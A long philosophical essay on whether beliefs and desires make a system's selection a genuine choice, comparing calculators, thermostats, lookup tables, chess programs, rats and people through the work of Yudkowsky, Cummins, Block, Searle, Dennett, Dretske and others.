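# Whether Beliefs and Desires Make an Agent's Selection a Genuine Choice

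## The question and the systems it compares

A person who takes tea rather than coffee has made a choice. A pocket calculator that shows 5 after someone enters 2 + 3 has also produced one of many possible outputs, but hardly anyone would say that it chose the 5. The usual explanation is that the person took the tea because of what they wanted and believed, whereas the calculator only carried out a mechanical process. But a brain is a mechanism too. If the activity of nerve cells can explain the hand's movement towards the teapot as fully as circuits explain the 5, it is not obvious what the wanting and believing add. This question matters to philosophers of action, philosophers of mind and participants in the free will debate, who often use the same words for different things.

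### The exchange of 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (June 2008), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, responds to an objection he expected to his writing about artificial intelligence, that a machine cannot make choices because it could not have done anything other than what it did. He argues that "could" describes the options a deciding mechanism considers, whether or not physics leaves those options open.

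A commenter who signed as Hopefully Anonymous was unconvinced and suggested that human deliberation might be an illusion, like that of a child who seems to be playing a video game that is really running on autoplay. Yudkowsky replied in his own comment thread that a person's decision is a choice "just as much as a calculator is adding numbers", whether or not someone had designed or predicted it, and whether or not any other outcome was physically possible.

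Yudkowsky compares two descriptions, "this is adding" and "this is choosing", and argues that each can be true of a mechanism whose parts and laws fix what it does. We still say a calculator adds after learning how its circuit works, and by the same reasoning we can still say a person chooses after learning how the brain works. This doesn't imply that calculators choose. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, a decision procedure has to suppose several different outputs of its own, work out what would follow from each, and rank the results, and an adding circuit does none of these things.

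The analogy shows that a mechanical explanation need not refute a higher-level description, but not that "choosing" is the same sort of description as "adding", with a clear test for when it applies. Several opponents objected on this point. Hopefully Anonymous called the line "an arbitrary claim grounded in aesthetics", since one could point at the same process, recite the same list of things that do not matter, and conclude that it is not a choice. Another commenter, Caledonian, asked which properties a thing must have to be called a choice. Hopefully Anonymous replied that people tend to think vision works like a movie camera, which it does not, and that the popular idea of choice may likewise require properties that no brain has. What remains is something observable, like the direction in which a fire burns or the orbit of Mars, and the word "choice" may only obscure it.

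Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter called poke imagined someone ignorant of celestial mechanics who claims that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit and, after a lesson in the subject, still insists that it could be anywhere if it wanted to. To poke, this means only that Mars would be elsewhere if Mars were different. The comparison overlooks the role of wanting, which is the point in dispute. Wanting plays no part in moving Mars, but, at least on the ordinary view, it helps cause the hand movements of the person with the tea.

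Joseph Knecht raised a different objection. Suppose somebody installs hardware in Yudkowsky's brain that takes it over and runs the installer's deliberations there, ending in a murder. The right sort of process has occurred in Yudkowsky's brain, but Knecht found it hard to accept that Yudkowsky would have chosen the killing or would deserve the blame. He concluded that the concept of choice can't be repaired and should be abandoned, like phlogiston and caloric, substances that scientists once invoked to explain burning and heat. A commenter called Constant thought this was the wrong precedent. "Fire" and "heat" are older words than "phlogiston" and "caloric", and they outlived the theories because they name things that anyone can observe. Robin Z added that fire has no sharp boundary either, since similar chemical reactions happen in many other places, and that the boundary of choice may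 be just as blurred.

Kip Werking had the most to say about desire of these critics, in a comment on *The Ultimate Source* (2008), which Yudkowsky posted the next day. Werking imagined that an alien created him five seconds ago and implanted in him a desire to pick up an apple, which he then does. He argued that nobody ever had this in mind when speaking of free will, and that people wanted the phrase to protect them from exactly this situation. Yudkowsky replied that a desire strong enough to leave no moment of uncertainty might produce no feeling of freedom, and that fearing an alien with further plans is different from fearing physics. He also maintained that people do choose, even if choosing does not work the way they think it does.

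Werking makes a strong case against a certain idea of freedom, but a much weaker one against the idea that acting on a desire is choosing. A reader could accept everything he says about the alien and still hold that the apple-picker selected the apple because he wanted it, and that no calculator has ever selected a 5 for that reason.

About six years later, a commenter called TheAncientGeek dismissed the calculator line by saying, "That's a matter of definitions, not fact." The comment is half right. People partly decide which processes to call a "choice", but whether a given system compares options, or contains anything that works as a desire, is a matter of fact.

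### Six systems

Arguments that compare the calculator directly with the person tend to work poorly because the two differ in many ways at once. Four more systems make it possible to examine these differences one at a time.

- A pocket calculator turns key presses into patterns of high and low voltage, and its fixed circuits turn the patterns for 2, 3 and "add" into the pattern that lights up a 5.
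- A thermostat of the older kind contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools until it closes a switch and starts the heating, and that bends back and opens the switch as the room warms.
- A lookup table pairs every possible input with a stored output, and the device that uses it finds the row for the input and emits whatever stands there.
- A chess program tries out moves and replies on an internal model of the board, scores the positions that result, and plays the move that leads to the best score against good replies.
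- A rat that presses a lever has received food after earlier presses, and the changes that those episodes left in its brain make it press again when it is hungry.
- A person at the breakfast table sees the tea and the coffee, remembers what each is like, perhaps thinks about the morning ahead, and reaches for one of them, all by way of nerve cells that excite and inhibit one another.

Some of these systems are included because of what they share with another on the list. A lookup table with 100 rows gives the sum of any two one-digit numbers, so its answers match the calculator's. Covering numbers of up to eight digits would take 10^16 rows, one for each of the 100 million times 100 million pairs, but the table would work in the same way. Any difference between the table and the calculator is therefore internal and does not show in their answers. The thermostat has a part that varies with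 the temperature and a setting that the temperature is meant to reach, which look like a simple belief and desire. The chess program works out what would follow from its moves, but only in chess. The rat has needs of its own, which the machines on the list do not obviously have, but only the person can be asked to explain a selection.

### Belief, desire and direction of fit

The philosopher Allen Stairs (2014) gives an everyday example of acting for a reason in an answer to a reader on the website AskPhilosophers. He might go to the food co-op for lunch, rather than to the sandwich shop, because he knows that the co-op is serving vegan tacos that day and he likes the way they make them. The explanation needs both his knowledge of the menu and his liking for the tacos. Someone with only one of these would have no special reason to go.

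The half about the menu is a belief, a state that represents how things are and guides action accordingly. The half about liking is a desire, a state that sets or ranks outcomes for the agent to bring about. "Desire" here covers more than craving. A person who goes to the dentist without any enthusiasm still has a desire to go in this sense, because they rank going above not going.

An example from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe shows how belief and desire differ. In *Intention* (1957), she describes a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. Suppose the list includes butter, but the basket holds margarine instead. If the list is the shopper's, he has made the mistake and should change what is in the basket, but if it is the detective's, the detective has made the mistake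 and should change the list.

Later philosophers named this contrast direction of fit and used it to tell beliefs from desires. A belief is like the detective's record, which should be changed if it doesn't match the world. A desire is like the shopper's list, in that a mismatch gives the agent a reason to change the world instead. Suppose a person wants tea and believes there is tea in the tin, but finds that it holds coffee. The person drops the belief at once but still wants tea, and may go to the shop to buy some.

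Decisions fit this scheme less neatly because a decision both describes what a person will do and brings it about. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter under *Possibility and Could-ness*, observed that an ordinary belief does not determine the fact it is about, but a person who decides forms something like a belief about what he will do, and this determines what he does.

A more serious limit of direction of fit is that it distinguishes beliefs from desires in a system that has them, but doesn't identify which systems do. A thermostat's strip follows the temperature of the room, as a belief should follow the facts, and its setting, like a desire, stays fixed while the heating changes the room. If that were sufficient, every thermostat would have beliefs. Anyone who finds this absurd needs to explain what the thermostat lacks.

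Beliefs and desires are both intentional states, meaning they are about something. In the example, the belief is about the tin and the desire is about tea. "Intentional" in this technical sense does not mean "on purpose", so a belief that someone forms without meaning to is as intentional as a plan. An intentional agent is a system that acts towards goals on the basis of its beliefs and desires.

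A mechanistic explanation accounts for a system's behavior by its physical parts and their causal interactions, without reference to reasons. Determinism is the thesis that the complete present state of the world, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Compatibilism is the view that free choice can exist even if determinism is true. Robin Z told Yudkowsky that the position in Yudkowsky's post was almost exactly what philosophers call classical compatibilism.

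Mechanism and determinism are different, though easily confused. A chess program that breaks ties between equally good moves with a truly random signal, say from a radioactive source, is not deterministic, yet an engineer can explain it fully in mechanistic terms. Caledonian made a related point in the 2008 thread, that nobody knows whether the laws of physics permit only one outcome from a given starting state. If they permit several, determinism is false, but that does not help answer whether nerve cells leave any room for reasons.

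### Three questions and four answers

A reader had heard that some philosophers trace every action to the agent's beliefs and desires, and asked how people could then choose their actions. People do not choose their desires, the reader argued, and cannot simply decide to disbelieve that the earth goes round the sun. Stairs replied that the reader had confused separate questions, and that people perform actions and pick one lunch over another whether or not those choices are free in some ultimate sense.

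Comparing a calculator with a person raises three separate questions: whether the system has beliefs and desires, whether its selection is a choice, and whether a mechanical explanation of what it does rules out the other two descriptions. Answering one does not settle the others. A person who sneezes has beliefs and desires, but the sneeze is not a choice. A chess program selects a move after comparing it with others, and someone could call that a choice while doubting that the program believes anything. Someone could also deny that a calculator has beliefs because nothing in its mechanism functions as a belief, without holding that a mechanical explanation rules beliefs out.

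Yudkowsky is most definite about the mechanical explanation. He writes in *Thou Art Physics* that physics underlies human decisions and includes them, and "does not explain them away". Hopefully Anonymous cannot refute this just by pointing to the mechanism, since the calculator still adds even though a mechanism explains how. The objection also needs the premise that "choice" refers to something no mechanism can achieve, as "perpetual motion machine" does. Hopefully Anonymous drew that comparison. Whether the premise is true depends on what choosing requires, and the main positions differ on this.

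The first view is that creatures with beliefs and desires differ in kind from calculating devices, so no increase in speed or complexity would turn calculating into choosing. The second is that the difference lies in internal structure, mainly in whether the mechanism represents several options and selects among them by their consequences. On this view, some machines might choose, and some human movements would not count as choices. The third is that the difference is one of degree or of best explanation. It is right to attribute beliefs, desires and choices to a system to the extent that doing so explains and predicts what the system does better than the alternatives. The last is that there is no difference, because people also only compute, so either both people and calculators choose or neither does.

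An imaginary device shows how far apart these views are. Suppose an impossibly large lookup table held the chess program's move for every position that can arise. The table and the program would play identical games. If choice depends on structure, the program may be choosing its moves, but the table certainly is not. If it depends on the best explanation of the moves, an observer who sees only the board has as much reason to attribute a plan to the table as to the program. A defender of the difference in kind will say that neither chooses, since neither wants to win. Someone who thinks that people only compute will ask what "wants" adds to an account of the table, the program or their human opponent.

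## Whether a pocket calculator calculates

Yudkowsky's comparison relies on his assumption that a calculator adds. Most people would agree, but adding is an operation on numbers, and a calculator contains only voltages. Some philosophers conclude that it adds only because its users interpret it as adding. Others hold that it adds as literally as a person does, and even that it thinks. If the calculator's adding depends on us, it is a poor model for choices, because a choice is supposed to belong to whoever makes it.

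### From key presses to sums

No device can literally take in the number 2, because a number is not a state of a physical device or an event in one. A device can, however, contain numerals, which are physical states that stand for numbers. Cummins (1989) uses this difference in *Interpretational Semantics* to set out the standard explanation of adding machines. Whenever someone presses clear, 2, plus, 3 and equals, the circuits cause the display to light up in a certain pattern, and other presses produce other patterns. This process amounts to addition because we can interpret the presses as 2 and 3 and the pattern as 5, and because the same method of interpretation gives the right sum for other presses too.

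Cummins calls this the Tower Bridge picture, after the London bridge with a roadway below and a walkway above. Along the bottom, the machine goes from key presses to display. Along the top, addition goes from a pair of numbers to their sum. The towers are the interpretation, which links the presses and the display to the numbers they stand for. If g is the function from presses to displays and I is the interpretation, the machine adds when, for any presses x and display y,

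g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

The machine shows y after x exactly when y stands for the sum of the numbers that x stands for. This must hold even for sums nobody has entered. If someone were to enter 4 and 4, the pattern for 8 would normally have to follow. A broken device that once happened to show 5 after 2 + 3 is therefore not an adding machine.

On this account, the shape of a figure on the display does not by itself determine which number it represents in the machine. Suppose a factory mislabels the keys and crosses the wires to the display. The figure that looks like a 5 still means five to us, but it now functions as a different number in the machine. We could identify that number by finding the interpretation under which the machine adds. Cummins imagines an archaeologist who knows from old documents that an object is an adding machine but doesn't know how to enter numbers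 or read the results. Cummins concludes that the machine represents numbers because it adds, more than the other way round.

Not every interpretation is allowed. The same machine does not count as multiplying, for example, even though entering 2 and 2 displays 4, which is also their product. Entering 1 and 3 also displays 4, but their product is 3, so the same figure would have to mean four in one case and three in the other. A user could keep the multiplication reading only by ignoring the display and working out the product on paper, but then the user would be doing the multiplying. Cummins therefore requires the machine, not the interpretation, to do the calculating, though he admits that he cannot define this exactly.

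A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths, which suggests why calculating is hard to define. We can also treat an adding machine as multiplying if we read every number n, on entry and on the display, as 2ⁿ. The entries 2 and 3 then stand for 4 and 8, and the displayed 5 stands for 32, their product. This reading is the same for every sum and depends on what the display shows. It is unclear whether it requires too much interpretation by the person using the machine.

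### One gate, two functions

We can also interpret the smallest parts of the circuit in more than one way. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block describes a logic gate with two inputs and one output, each at either 4 or 7 volts. The output is 4 volts when both inputs are 4 volts, and 7 volts otherwise. To say what the gate computes, we have to treat one voltage as 1 and the other as 0. If 4 volts is 1, it is an AND gate, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, but if 4 volts is 0, it is an OR gate, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1.

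| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | With 4 volts as 1 | With 4 volts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 4 | 1 AND 1 = 1 | 0 OR 0 = 0 |
| 4, 7 | 7 | 1 AND 0 = 0 | 0 OR 1 = 1 |
| 7, 4 | 7 | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |
| 7, 7 | 7 | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 1 = 1 |

An engineer with a voltmeter can fill in the first two columns, but they don't show whether the device is "really" an AND gate or an OR gate.

The same effect occurs with addition. Block also describes a circuit that adds two one-digit binary numbers. It sends both digits to an AND gate and to an exclusive-or gate, which gives 1 when its inputs differ. The exclusive-or gate supplies the right-hand digit of the answer and the AND gate supplies the digit to carry, so 1 and 1 give 10, the binary numeral for two. If we reverse our reading of every voltage, the same circuit gives one for 0 and 0, two for 0 and 1, and three for 1 and 1. Each result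 is one more than the sum, so on this reading the circuit is not an adder.

The physics of the gate allows more than one reading of its voltages, but far from every reading. No relabelling could make the gate in the table an exclusive-or gate, for example. Exclusive-or gives 1 for two of the four input combinations and 0 for the other two, whereas this gate's output is at 4 volts for one combination and at 7 volts for the other three. Relabelling the voltages can't change how many combinations produce each one.

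### Hauser's argument that his calculator thinks

Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, published a debate they had held at a philosophy colloquium in 1991. Larry Hauser, who calls his calculator Cal, argued as follows:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore, Cal thinks.

Both premises look obvious and the conclusion follows from them, yet most people reject the conclusion. The natural reply is that Cal only seems to calculate, because it lacks something that real calculating requires. Hauser answers that anyone who proposes such a requirement must apply it to people as well. The requirement fails if it implies that people don't think, or that nobody could tell whether they do.

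Consciousness is an obvious candidate for what a calculator lacks, since there is presumably nothing it is like to be one. Hauser replies that we cannot inspect other people's consciousness either, so if we judged by consciousness, we would have to doubt that anyone else thinks, which we don't. This is a good point about how we decide who thinks, but it does not show that thinking can occur without consciousness. We may infer that other people are conscious because they resemble us, and Cal does not resemble us much.

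People often complain that computers have no will of their own and can only do what we tell them. If the evidence for having a will is a feeling of freedom, Hauser says, the problem of other minds comes back. If the evidence is something else, the objector has to show that some human acts are free in a sense that determinism would exclude, and that no computer's acts are. Hauser has no idea how anyone could show this, and he is much surer that people have beliefs and desires than he is of any such doctrine. William Rapaport agrees in his commentary on the paper, and adds that calculators do things their makers never deliberately built in. On many models, entering a number, pressing × and then repeatedly pressing = raises the number to successively higher powers, though this is often missing from the manual.

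A harder objection to answer is that a single ability does not make a mind, and that thinking requires many connected abilities. Hauser imagines programming his laptop, Sparky, to add by the same procedure as Cal. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal does not, just because Sparky can do other things. Hauser could also work through Cal's procedure by hand, and then he would certainly be calculating.

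Rapaport replied that "thinking" covers a range. At the minimal end it means having at least one mental ability, and in that sense the argument is sound but not very exciting. At the maximal end it means having all or most mental abilities, roughly enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In that sense calculating isn't thinking, and Cal doesn't think. Hauser objected that his cat would fail the Turing test too, although she knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out. He also denied that "thinking" has two senses. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass, but both contain water in the same sense.

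Hauser seems to be right about the word "calculates", but this gives little reason to think that Cal chooses. He claims only that Cal has at least one kind of mental state. Cal could add without having desires, just as Hauser's cat has desires without being able to add. So even if Cal thinks whenever it adds, it may not prefer the 5 to any other number.

Rapaport also wondered how simple a calculator could become. He imagined one that can only add 2 and 3, and then a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, an idea he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He suspected that the boundary lies between devices that run and static texts. Cummins's account suggests a different reason to exclude the cardboard, that no other entry would produce another answer. But this reason also counts against the running device if it can only do one sum, because there is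 little difference between adding 2 and 3 and showing a 5 whenever someone presses a button.

### Whether the symbols mean anything to Cal

Another objection is that Cal's symbols mean nothing to Cal. A name on a page has its meaning only because people use or interpret it that way, and we could decide tomorrow that it stands for somebody else. This is called derived meaning, and the 5 on a calculator's display looks like a clear case of it. Hauser warns that this objection easily turns into the one about consciousness. If the only difference between his adding and Cal's is that he is aware of what the symbols mean, the objection adds nothing new. The objector has to point to a difference that others can observe.

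Dretske (1985), in *Machines and the Mental*, tried to supply one. Ansgar Beckermann quotes the address in a German reply, Beckermann (1989), *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* ("Understanding Meaning as a Mark of the Mental"). Dretske's example is a dog that has learned to sniff out marijuana in luggage. The smell produces a state in the dog's brain that occurs when marijuana is nearby, and in that sense the state means that marijuana is present. The state also makes the dog wag its tail, but according to Dretske, "it isn't the fact that it means this that explains the tail movement". He says that when he smells marijuana himself and wags a finger, the meaning of his internal state does help to explain the movement. He thinks machines are like the dog, in that the meaning of their internal states does not help to explain what they do.

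His claim is easy to believe of a calculator. If everyone agreed tomorrow that the figure 5 would mean four, shopkeepers would start to misread their totals, but the circuits would light up the same segments as before. The meaning of the symbols affects how we use the answer but not how the machine produces it.

According to Hauser, Dretske also explained why machine symbols lack a meaning of their own. A person's word "dog" is causally linked to actual dogs through sight and sound, while the string "dog" in a computer's memory has no such link. Hauser thinks this requirement is too strict, because someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red. Helen Keller could neither see nor hear, so on Dretske's view most of the words in her own books would have meant nothing, or much less, to her.

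Numerals are a harder case for Dretske, because nobody perceives the number two and it does not cause anything. At most, he could require that a system be able to apply its numerals by counting. A person cut off from all outside sensation could still count breaths, or the times they had carried a digit in mental addition. Hauser argues that if such counting is enough, Cal's numerals mean numbers so long as Cal can count key presses or the iterations of a loop.

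Rapaport pointed out that Cal, a pocket calculator, can't count key presses. He thought Hauser did not need to claim that it could, since Cal's wiring already connects the keys and the display with internal states that serve as the numbers. But Cal cannot set itself a problem or interpret its own answer, and Rapaport considered that a real shortcoming if "thinking" is meant in its maximal sense. Neither Hauser nor Rapaport addresses Dretske's other claim. Even if these connections make Cal's numerals mean numbers, that meaning might explain nothing about which segments light up.

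Beckermann attacks that claim by arguing that meaning as such does not cause behavior in people either. Causes act through their properties, as when a match sets fire to a haystack because it is burning and close enough. If a sign's meaning were the property that made someone shout "Fire!", that person would have to shout at every sign with this meaning, including sentences in languages they had never learned, which nobody does.

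Dretske's defense is that a doorbell means someone is at the door because its ringing correlates with visitors, and exposure to this correlation changes how a person's brain responds to the sound. Beckermann answers with the example of a dog called Hasso, who has learned that a bell means a full bowl in the kitchen. If the correlation is enough for meaning to explain behavior, then the bell's meaning explains Hasso's behavior too, and Dretske loses his contrast between people and dogs. Beckermann does not think it is enough. If Hasso's owner started ringing the bell only when it rains, the bell would mean rain, but Hasso would still run to the kitchen. Both dogs and people act on the meaning they have learned to attach to a sign, which may differ from its actual meaning.

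Hasso's response to the bell varies with his situation. If he is already in the kitchen, he may just turn round. If the door is shut, he may jump out of a window and come back in through the garden door. If he isn't hungry, he stays on the sofa. Beckermann takes this as evidence that the dog believes there is food in the bowl. He therefore proposes that a system understands a sign if it can associate the sign with the state of affairs that the sign means. A machine could do this if its senses normally put it into a certain state when some fact held, and it could learn to enter the same state on perceiving a sign. A pocket calculator has no such senses and doesn't learn, so it fails the test, though other machines might pass.

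Beckermann's reply works for bells and other outward signs, but Dretske was also talking about internal states, and Beckermann admits that he needs a different account for those. A person can't act on a belief by forming a second belief about what the first one means, since that would be circular. Dretske later argued that learning can give an internal state's meaning a role in explaining behavior. That argument doesn't apply to a calculator with fixed circuits, because it never learned what its numerals stand for.

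### Searle's wall

Cummins and Block let interpretation settle part of what a device computes. Searle (1990) goes further in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, claiming that nothing computes except relative to an observer. He notes that a carburetor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody says one could be made of pigeons. In his view, a computer only needs states that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s, and everything has such states. He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in it matched the program's structure.

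People who study the mind as a computer often concede that nothing in a circuit corresponds directly to multiplying 6 by 8, but say that the circuit does at least manipulate 0s and 1s. Searle thinks the 0s and 1s depend on an observer just as much as the multiplication does. He contrasts the calculator, which only behaves as if it followed rules, with a person doing long division, who consciously follows the rules and writes down the next digit because of them.

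This differs from Searle's 1980 Chinese Room argument, which assumed that computers manipulate symbols and denied only that this gives the symbols meaning. By 1990 he also denied that there are any symbols in the machine until someone treats its states as symbols. In the Chinese Room, Searle imagines himself following a program's instructions to answer written questions in Chinese. He matches characters by their shapes, and his answers might pass for a native speaker's although he doesn't understand a word. He concludes that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. The usual reply is that the whole system of the man, the instructions and his notes might understand Chinese even if the man does not.

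Block has a good answer to the example of the wall. A device that computes a sum must also be able to give the right output for other inputs, such as 0 if both inputs had been 0. We can call two features of a wall 0 and 1, call some feature a moment later 1, and announce that the wall has computed 0 + 1 = 1. But this reading is fitted to a single run, and there is no reason to think that the wall would have behaved correctly in others. Cummins's condition about sums that nobody has entered rules out the wall for the same reason.

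Searle expected that a stricter definition might keep walls from running WordStar, but he thought the main problem would remain, because someone still has to assign the 0s and 1s. He says we might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they would not function as chairs until someone used or regarded them as chairs. Block accepts that what a device computes is partly, but not entirely, up to us. The gate in the table supports him. Searle is right that its voltages do not determine whether it computes AND or OR, but no observer could interpret it as computing exclusive-or. When we say that a calculator adds, we describe a real causal pattern in the device, using one of several readings that the pattern allows.

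### From adding to choosing

Suppose someone connects the gate from the table to two weather instruments. One input is at 4 volts when the sky is cloudy, and the other is at 4 volts when the air pressure is falling. An output of 4 volts lights a lamp labelled "take the umbrella", and an output of 7 volts lights one labelled "leave it". One cloudy morning the first lamp comes on, and we could say that the gate has chosen to take the umbrella. If we swapped the labels, we could say that it had chosen to leave the umbrella behind, with the same weather and currents.

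Relabelling the tea as "coffee", however, does not change which drink the person reached for, and the person could correct an observer who got it wrong. Someone who thinks that beliefs and desires are also just readings of behavior will say that this difference is one of degree, because much of what the person says and does has to fit the reading, whereas almost any story fits the gate's two lamps. Either way, a match between inputs and outputs is enough for us to say that a device adds, but not that it chooses. For that, the system itself would have to contain something that is about the options, favors one of them, and helps explain which one it selects.

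## What makes an internal state a belief or a desire

Unlike the umbrella gate, a thermostat has a strip and a setting that look rather like a belief and a desire. Whether they really are depends on what makes an internal state a belief or a desire, and three American philosophers have given influential answers. For Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if we can predict its behavior well by assuming that it has them. Fred Dretske looked at how a state came to control movement, and Donald Davidson looked at the many other beliefs that any single belief requires.

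### Belief as successful prediction

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do. Anyone can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery inside. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn. We then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In chess, the rules usually allow many moves, but perhaps half a dozen make any sense, and we expect a competent opponent to play one of them.

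Dennett claims that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if we can predict its behavior reliably and extensively by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He calls this approach the intentional stance. In a later essay, "Intentional Systems Theory" (2009), he defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from this stance, and holds that there is no further question of whether its beliefs are real.

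Dennett considers the objection that his account would give beliefs and desires to everything, even the lectern he is speaking from. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it stays put, and it does. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up a belief and a desire to match, so we learned nothing new from the intentional stance. With people and many animals, the stance is often the only practical way to predict behavior.

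This reply seems to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. Robert Nozick asked Dennett to imagine Martians whose physics is so good that they can predict every movement on Wall Street from the particles alone. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us, so perhaps from their point of view we have none. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss what many different physical events have in common. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 General Motors shares, countless other finger movements and vibrations of the vocal cords would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. A Martian who calculated only the actual movements would not see this. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

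Dennett is willing, half in jest, to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is off. But he thinks these beliefs have little content, because the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing in it is specifically about heat, so at best it believes that some A is too F. Dennett then imagines adding to the device step by step. It gets an eye that recognizes shivering people, an ear that picks up complaints, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold. It chooses the fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without internal changes, until in practice only one interpretation fits, although in principle others always remain.

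The computer scientist John McCarthy was more willing to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) gives it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no beliefs about anything else, including whether the heat is on. He admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and says he is partly trying to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy. He holds that we may ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person.

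McCarthy sets conditions on which beliefs we should ascribe to a system. A good set should include the obvious consequences of its members, change sensibly as new information arrives, and lead to actions that serve the system's goals. It should also be as small as the system's behavior allows, which rules out ascribing any beliefs to stones. He gives an example from his own house, where the upstairs was once too hot. The upstairs thermostat might have mistakenly "believed" that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat might have mistakenly "believed" that the water was cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve had stuck. Describing the system this way helps someone find a fault, though a plumber could have listed the same possibilities without using mental terms.

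He compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. We can rarely prove that a solution is unique, but we almost never find two unless the message is very short. A thermostat with three states and one switch is like a very short message. This explains why Dennett could so easily interpret it as regulating water or trains, and why the same difficulty hardly arises with people.

A pocket calculator is a weaker candidate for beliefs and desires than the thermostat, although its circuits are more complicated. McCarthy thinks it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, and perhaps also to a computer's basic hardware without its program, which is about the closest thing to a calculator that he discusses. In Dennett's terms, the calculator resembles the alarm clock. We predict that it will show 5 because we know what it is for. Adding that it wants to show the right sum and believes this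 to be 5 doesn't change our prediction.

### Evidence of agency, or agency itself

Many people who accept that the intentional stance is useful still think Dennett has the explanation backwards. In their view, we can predict people by their beliefs because people already have those beliefs. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) revises Dennett's view to reflect this. He treats a good intentional explanation as an indicator of agency, much as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. Likewise, the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

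The two versions give the same answer in most cases but can differ on the giant lookup table that plays the chess program's moves. If wanting to win is just being predictable as a player who wants to win, the table wants to win. If predictability is only evidence of wanting to win, we can look inside the table and change our minds. List would not let us dismiss the table simply because it works by a mechanism, since people do too. But he requires states that function as beliefs and desires, and a row of stored moves may contain neither. His version fits better with how people reason about agents elsewhere. Someone who discovers that a lifelike figure is a puppet concludes that it never had beliefs, even if assuming that it did predicted its behavior very well.

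That still leaves open what a good intentional explanation is. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a test he calls the unity condition. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so saying that the animal wants food adds nothing. Another animal gets food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. In each case, it does something that would get it food, or would do so in situations that look much the same to it. No account of its muscles and chemistry groups these episodes together, so we have a reason to mention its wants and beliefs.

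Bennett uses this condition to exclude thermostats, which have one stimulus and one response. A calculator is a slightly harder case. The entries 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 share only the plus key, but both sum to 5. Saying that the machine adds fully captures what unites them. It has only one way to show a 5, and it does not switch to another if a segment of the display fails. By contrast, even a hungry rat will usually find another way to the food when its first route is closed.

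### Redescribing anything as an agent

Economists and computer scientists often describe an agent as something that maximizes utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. Unfortunately, we can describe any rule at all in this way. Let f be the rule that takes a system from its inputs x to its outputs y, and define the utility u by

u(x, y) = 1 if y = f(x), and u(x, y) = 0 otherwise.

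A system that follows f always gets the highest possible utility. The calculator therefore maximizes utility by displaying sums, and the lectern does so by staying where it is. If anything that maximizes some utility function is an agent, then every system is an agent.

The obvious repair is to charge for the description. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the concession that we can describe every physical system either as an agent, which pursues a goal, or as a device, which responds mechanically to its inputs. They then ask which description makes the observed behavior more probable. For a sequence of inputs x and outputs y, their formula is

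P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

M_d is the probability of the outputs given the inputs if the system is a device. To find it, the observer lists possible devices, calculates how probable each one makes the outputs, and takes a weighted average of those probabilities. M_g is the same kind of average over agents with different goals. The agents need not be perfectly rational. Each picks one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some worse action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over values of ε. The formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, for an observer who starts out thinking agent and device equally likely.

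The weights deal with the made-up utility function. In the most general version, a description that takes ℓ bits to write down gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves it. A description of the utility of following f has to include f, so it is longer than f alone but predicts the behavior no better, and it gets a lower weight. A goal is worth mentioning when a short statement of it replaces a long list of reactions. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. One of its neural networks plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. For a thermostat, "heat if the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple, so Orseau and colleagues agree with Dennett that it is a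 borderline case. By the same reasoning, a calculator is not even a borderline case, because the goal of displaying the sum already contains the rule for adding.

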